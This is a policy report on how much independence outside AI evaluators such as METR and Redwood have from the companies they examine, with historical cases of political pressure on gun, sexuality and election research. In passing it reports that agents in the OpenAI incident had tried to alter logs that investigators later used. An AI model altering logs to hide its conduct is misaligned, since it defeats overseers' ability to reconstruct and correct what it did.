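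Hugging Face also published a timeline, and its date for the end of the attack matches the transcripts. Fortune reported OpenAI's unflattering admission that it did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings, but METR and Redwood had no authority to confirm anything in OpenAI's account.

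### Different terms for different evaluators

The Stanford and Oxford labs that studied Claude's users with Anthropic's Clio tool saw much less raw material than the investigators at OpenAI did, but they had a firmer right to publish. The table compares four arrangements.

| Evaluation | What the outsiders saw | Who paid | What the company could remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen, 2025 | Public models | METR's donors | Nothing |
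| METR's Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models at four companies and some non-public evidence | METR's donors, with free use of models | Non-public evidence |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 2026 | About 1,300 full transcripts and the message board | METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in OpenAI credits | Any non-public information except the scope and terms |
| Stanford and Oxford at Anthropic, 2026 | Summaries of conversations, after Anthropic's review | Anthropic paid for the Clio runs | Private or confidential details, help with breaking its rules, and inaccuracies |

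The more private information a company shows an outside evaluator, the more the company can remove from what the evaluator publishes. METR can publish whatever it wants about Chinese models because it sees only what the public can see. A company that opens its files will always want to protect trade secrets, so an evaluator's independence depends on who decides what counts as a trade secret. In all three cases where a company gave access, the company had a large say in that decision.

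### Subpoenas for the critics

Companies can also pressure outsiders who don't depend on them for access, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits. Musk was suing OpenAI and runs a competing AI company, so OpenAI was entitled to find out whether he was behind a campaign against it. That reason is much weaker for groups with no link to Musk, and a small nonprofit has to pay a lawyer to respond even if the request turns up nothing.

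A similar demand could do more damage to an evaluator. METR holds secrets from several rival developers, and one of them could subpoena documents about another. A court could limit the request or keep the documents sealed. But a developer deciding whether to show METR an unreleased model would have to consider the risk, and might share less.

### Who hires the auditor?

Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which Altman promised to match, would give outsiders more time. The three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI were small trials of this approach. A permanent evaluator could have watched the message boards appear in May, instead of reconstructing them in August from logs that agents had tried to alter. But the host company would still choose whom to admit and could withdraw its promise. Amodei's phrase "report incidents" also doesn't specify who would receive the reports, and the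 public would learn nothing from an evaluator who could report only to the company's managers.

The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 29 are to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and because the accord is voluntary, it could not legally stop a company from replacing an auditor it found too strict. METR could not accept payment for this work without breaking its own rule, so the work will probably go to firms that depend on client fees.

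Financial auditing has the same weakness, since companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Law and professional rules make that tolerable. At a large American public company, a committee of the board, rather than management, hires the auditor, the auditor's opinion is public, and regulators can punish a firm that signs off on false accounts. AI auditors have no comparable regulator and no settled standard to apply. The federal center could help write a standard, but the administration has not published the framework for its own voluntary reviews of new models, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump to release in September.

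State legislators have proposed some of these rules. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection in injury lawsuits. Developers could choose among the approved organizations, so a lenient one might attract the most customers unless the attorney general withdrew its approval. AB 1405, another California bill from that year, would have AI auditors enroll with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. That would help against dishonest auditors, but it would not make findings public when an auditor's contract keeps them private.

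Illinois will require audits from 2028. A mandatory audit removes a company's freedom to refuse all outside examination, which is the power that matters most in METR's case. A company could still drop a strict auditor for a lenient one unless the law fixed the auditor's term, or had the state assign auditors and collect the fees. Illinois may have few imitators, because the FRONTIER Act in Congress would block states from imposing new requirements on outside auditing.

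The reader who denied that the Hugging Face investigation was independent wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. Its investigators don't need an airline's invitation, and the airline doesn't edit their conclusions. An AI version could have examined OpenAI's systems from May onward and asked all the questions that the July agreement left out. But it would also be a federal agency, under an administration that reportedly forced out the head of its AI testing center over his past job at Anthropic. To prevent that, Congress would have to give the new agency's members fixed terms and the right to publish without White House approval. Until then, METR's donors protect it from that kind of dismissal, but OpenAI and its rivals decide what it sees.

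## What do earlier cases show about political pressure on research?

Few researchers admit in print, as METR and Redwood did, that pressure has affected their work, so people who study its effects usually have to count papers, survey scientists or read court records. They have done this for three earlier American disputes over research on gun injuries, sexual behavior and election rumors.

### Gun research after 1996

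In 1996 Congress added a sentence to the funding bill for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that barred the agency from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The provision is called the Dickey Amendment, after Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican. According to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*, the National Rifle Association lobbied for it, and Congress also cut the CDC's budget by exactly the amount the agency had spent on firearm research. By 2011 Congress had extended similar language to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research.

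The sentence did not forbid research, but Greenberg (2018), in *Spending bill's gun research line*, quotes Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's injury center at the time, on the message he took from it: "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." The agency briefly kept funding some gun studies, but Rosenberg lost his job in 1999 and the funding plummeted. David Hemenway of Harvard told Greenberg that the CDC always had some flexibility but expected Congress to threaten its budget if a study found that more guns were bad for public health. In 2015 House Republicans wrote that the provision was meant to keep any money from going to gun research, which goes well beyond its wording. Dickey came to regret the result, saying "It wasn't necessary that all research stop," according to Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA*.

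Officials avoided work that the law allowed, which is a clear chilling effect. It is harder to say how much this reduced research. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, searched a large database for articles on American gun violence and calculated their share of everything published in the same medical and social science fields. They used a statistical method to find the years when the trend changed.

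| Years | Average yearly change in the share | Federal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | Up 18% | No restriction |
| 1996–2002 | No clear change | Dickey Amendment and the CDC budget cut |
| 2002–2011 | Down 8% | The same limits, and very little health funding |
| 2011–2018 | Up 20% | Limits extended to the NIH, but encouragement from President Obama from 2013 |

A share that falls 8% a year for nine years shrinks by more than half. The trend first changed in the year of the amendment, but the share in the social sciences alone kept growing until 2001. The revival is also hard to explain by the limits alone, because it began just as Congress was extending them. Chien and colleagues claim only that scarce federal money may explain part of the decline.

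John Lott, who runs the Crime Prevention Research Center and argues that gun ownership deters crime, told a House subcommittee that there had been no decline in firearms research. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, Lott (2019) counted 459 pages on firearms in medical journals in 1996 and 456 in 2012. Only 3.2% of the papers from 1992 to 2013 named a federal funder. He is right that the phrase "virtual ban" exaggerates. But he also reports that medical journals published 133% more articles on all subjects over the same period, so by his own count the share of articles on guns fell by more than half. One would expect flat totals if established researchers kept working and few new ones joined them.

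Federal funding for gun violence research returned after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. Congress confirmed that year that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and in 2019 it agreed to spend $25 million a year on the research. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers guns, counted at least $137.1 million in federal grants since 2020, compared with $24.5 million in the five years before. HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* reports that publications rose 86% between 2017–19 and 2020–22, and that clinical trials rose 90%. The rise in publications is weaker evidence for the effect of funding than the title suggests, because a field growing by 20% a year would have published about 75% more anyway. The rise in trials is better evidence because trials are expensive.

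The recovery is still partial. According to The Trace, researchers in seven states received 64% of the money. Kelly Drane of the Giffords Law Center, which supports gun control, blames a national shortage of researchers caused by the funding freeze. The CDC and NIH had funded no study of how guns move from legal sale to the black market, though leading researchers had asked for such work in 2018. Congress could also withdraw the money again. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) shows that Trump's budget request and the House bill would both have eliminated the CDC's $12.5 million for gun research. The final law kept it, along with the same amount for the NIH.

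### A list of 157 scientists

The gun researchers lost funding, so their case can't show the effect of political criticism alone. A 2003 dispute over NIH grants is better evidence, because the agency canceled none of them. In July, Representative Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to cancel five grants, four of them for studies of sexual behavior. The House rejected his proposal by two votes. In October, Republicans asked the NIH director to justify ten grants, and the next day a committee staffer mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant and defended them all.

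Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, studied what the scientists did next. She interviewed 30 of them by telephone and then sent a survey to all 162 people whose grants had come under attack. Eighty-two answered, a response rate of 51%. They reported these changes:

- 51% had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later NIH applications. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'".
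- 17% had dropped studies or not renewed them because they or their administrators thought the subject was politically hopeless.
- 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive. One had given up research on single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to married heterosexual couples.
- Four people had changed their careers, including one who left the country and one who left academic research.

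About 10% said they were proud to be on the list, but even scientists motivated by the attack censored some of their work. Only a third thought the controversy had hurt their own chances of getting NIH funding. Many of the others apparently believed that careful wording had protected them.

Kempner does not claim to have shown cause and effect, because the scientists were recalling events two or three years old and she had no comparison group of similar scientists who weren't on the list. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena her data, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could be skewed in either direction. Scientists also adjust every application to suit the funder, which Kempner tried to allow for by counting only changes that people attributed to the controversy.

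Her result also explains why outsiders have trouble measuring this kind of effect. Once scientists had removed the words that identified their subject, nobody could search the NIH database to see whether the agency was funding fewer studies of sexuality. A researcher who wanted to study why a hiring chatbot ranks applicants with Black-sounding names lower could likewise call the subject "ranking accuracy". The research might continue, but a keyword search like the one Strauss and colleagues ran could miss it.

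### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory, a team of eight that studied the abuse of social media, ran the Election Integrity Partnership with the University of Washington. The partnership tracked false and misleading claims about the 2020 and 2022 elections. A House Judiciary Committee report, quoted by The Free Press, said the partnership's cooperation with the Department of Homeland Security had let the government "launder its censorship activities". Critics now make a similar argument about AI safety experts.

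The committee subpoenaed the observatory in April 2023. The next month America First Legal, a group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, sued it and several other organizations on behalf of two conservative activists. According to Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled*, conservative groups sued the observatory or its researchers three times, and Stanford spent millions of dollars on legal defense. The committee also asked for documents from students and published their names.

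By June 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory's founding director, Alex Stamos, had left, and Stanford had not renewed research director Renée DiResta's contract. Other staff were looking for new jobs on the university's advice. The Election Integrity Partnership announced that it would not work on the 2024 election or later ones (Michigan Public, 2024). The work on child safety moved to another Stanford professor's group, and the observatory's journal and conference continued.

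Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory or given in to outside pressure, and said that the founding grants were running out. Platformer concluded that the university had decided the lab was more trouble than it was worth. Republicans on the committee celebrated the news and, in a post quoted by The Washington Times, listed their subpoena and their interview with Stamos as "robust oversight." Both parties had an interest in their accounts, because the Republicans wanted credit and Stanford did not want to appear to have backed down.

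The accounts are compatible, because a lab that spends its time on subpoenas and lawsuits is less attractive to new donors. But election research, which was under attack, ended, while child safety research, which has support in both parties, continued. That pattern fits political pressure better than a simple shortage of money, although the two kinds of work may have had different funders.

On July 1, 2026, a federal court in Louisiana dismissed the America First Legal suit. DiResta, a defendant, quotes the opinion in *Hines v. Stamos, Dismissed in Full*. It found an "absence of any factual basis" for the claim that the researchers had coerced platforms into censoring the two plaintiffs. The judge, Terry Doughty, had seemed unlikely to side with the researchers, because three years earlier he had restricted the government's contacts with social media companies in a related case. His ruling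 did not decide whether the partnership had been wise to work so closely with officials. The dismissal came two years after the observatory had stopped studying elections, too late to protect that research.

### The case for scrutiny

Critics of these researchers say Congress was doing its job, because taxpayers paid for the CDC and NIH studies and legislators have to decide whether a study of sexual behavior deserves money ahead of one on cancer. Kempner accepts that federally funded research is subject to congressional oversight. Lott argues that officials of both parties let politics influence which studies they fund. He cites a CDC-funded study, published under Obama, that described the backgrounds of young men involved in gun crime in Wilmington, Delaware, and then simply asserted that government programs would help.

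It was also fair for the House committee to ask Stanford whether officials had used a private group to do what the First Amendment forbids them to do. The committee could hardly have answered that without documents. But publishing students' names exposed the students to threats and didn't help answer the question.

Scientists also put pressure on one another. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reviews surveys in which between 9% and 25% of academics supported campaigns to dismiss colleagues who had reported controversial findings. Right-leaning academics censored themselves more than left-leaning ones. If universities discourage conservative findings, scrutiny by elected conservatives could in principle correct the balance, but only if it made neglected questions easier to study. None of these three cases shows that happening.

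Even legitimate oversight can have a chilling effect on research. The NIH answered Congress's questions in January 2004 and kept funding every study, but scientists still dropped topics.

### The grants that ended in 2025

The strongest comparable evidence for AI is the National Science Foundation's (NSF) cancellation of hundreds of grants in April 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, counted 402 worth $233 million, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Kelley and DiMolfetta report about 430 in *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. Nearly two dozen of the canceled projects dealt with disinformation, election security, the protection of computer-controlled equipment and a cybersecurity scholarship program.

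Some of the research was about AI's harms or how to limit them. One computer scientist was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others were helping people detect AI-generated fakes, according to IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching the public about AI. She told Times reporters Zimmer and Miller (2025) that she had received no explanation but suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in her summary.

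Officials rarely say they ended research because of its subject, but the NSF did. In an announcement reproduced by Indicator, the agency said it would not support research with the goal of combating misinformation "that could be used to infringe" on Americans' speech rights. House Republicans read the Dickey Amendment similarly in 2015, when they objected to gun studies that "could be used" to support future limits on guns. Judging research by what someone might later do with its findings can exclude almost any study of a disputed subject.

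Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had published a list of 3,483 NSF grants that he said promoted diversity programs or "neo-Marxist perspectives". Education Week (2025) reports that slightly more than half of the terminated grants were on this list. It also cites a ProPublica analysis that found many of the listed grants had nothing to do with diversity programs. In 2004, the NIH examined each grant on the list it had received and kept them all.

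These terminations and the official reason for them are documented, but their effect on AI research is less clear. None of the counts separates research on AI's harms from the rest, and no public study seems to have followed the researchers to see who found other money, changed subject or gave up.

### What surveys have asked

Surveys since 2025 suggest that many American academics are censoring themselves, but these surveys cover fields other than AI safety or all fields together. Bright Line Watch, a research group that monitors American democracy, polled 760 political scientists in 2025. According to Times Higher Education, nearly two-thirds said they were refraining from certain activities, mainly because of the political environment beyond campus, and a fifth said they were avoiding some research topics. Bright Line Watch's *Threats to democracy and academic freedom after Trump's second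 first 100 days* reports that most also saw no change in academic freedom at their own universities. Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, an April 2026 report on faculty in many fields, found that 11% said federal and state restrictions on research were compelling them to look for work in another state, overseas or outside academia.

No survey appears to have asked AI researchers whether politics has led them to drop a subject or soften a finding. Researchers would not be hard to reach, since O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, which they think is the largest such survey yet. But they asked about attitudes to the technology, so the answers can't show whether anyone's research has changed.

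Foreign researchers who study technology's effects also risk being excluded or deported. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners "complicit in censoring Americans". That December he said he was prepared to exclude or deport five people, including the leaders of two groups in the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, according to Law & Crime's *Marco Rubio is the one who's actually engaging in 'brazen' censorship*. The coalition sued. The government argued that the five had worked for or with foreign governments and that it was acting on their conduct, not their speech. *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked the policy in July 2026, ruling that the coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for protected viewpoints. In *Dispatch from the Coalition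 for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, Radsch (2026) writes that people have told her they no longer want to study these subjects. She belongs to the coalition and names nobody, so this is weak evidence of how common the fear is.

The evidence about departures from government comes from individual cases, such as the three directors who left the federal testing center. Nobody seems to have published a count of the AI specialists who left federal jobs, or surveyed a sample of them about why they left. The AI papers that NIST reportedly held back before Trump took office are closer than these departures to what Kempner measured.

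### Where the comparison fails

Congress could cut off money for federal gun research by changing one agency's budget. It doesn't have that control over most AI safety research, which companies and private donors fund. The gun case is somewhat reassuring about private funding, because foundations helped keep the field going and it began to grow again years before federal money returned. But Cassandra Crifasi, a gun researcher at Johns Hopkins, told The Trace that federal grants allow slower and broader studies than foundations usually support.

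AI research is more vulnerable to political pressure than gun research was because it depends on companies for data. Lott points out that most social science on guns uses figures that the FBI or the CDC has already collected. A gun researcher who lost a grant could still use those figures, but an AI researcher who loses a company's cooperation can see only what any customer can. Officials who wanted less research on chatbots and depression would therefore need to influence only a few companies. But those companies can afford long lawsuits, as Anthropic has shown.

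The 2025 terminations affected research on bias and misinformation, while the federal center kept testing for cyberattack and weapons risks. Gun research and sex research also dealt with everyday harms and touched on moral disputes. These precedents therefore apply better to research on societal impacts than to tests of whether a model can help build a bioweapon, which nobody in either party openly opposes.

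The gun case also suggests the effects will take time to appear. The share of articles on gun violence did not start to fall until 2002, six years after the amendment. Researchers whose grants ended in April 2025 would have published much of the funded work in 2026 or later, so a similar decline in university research on AI bias would still be hard to see.
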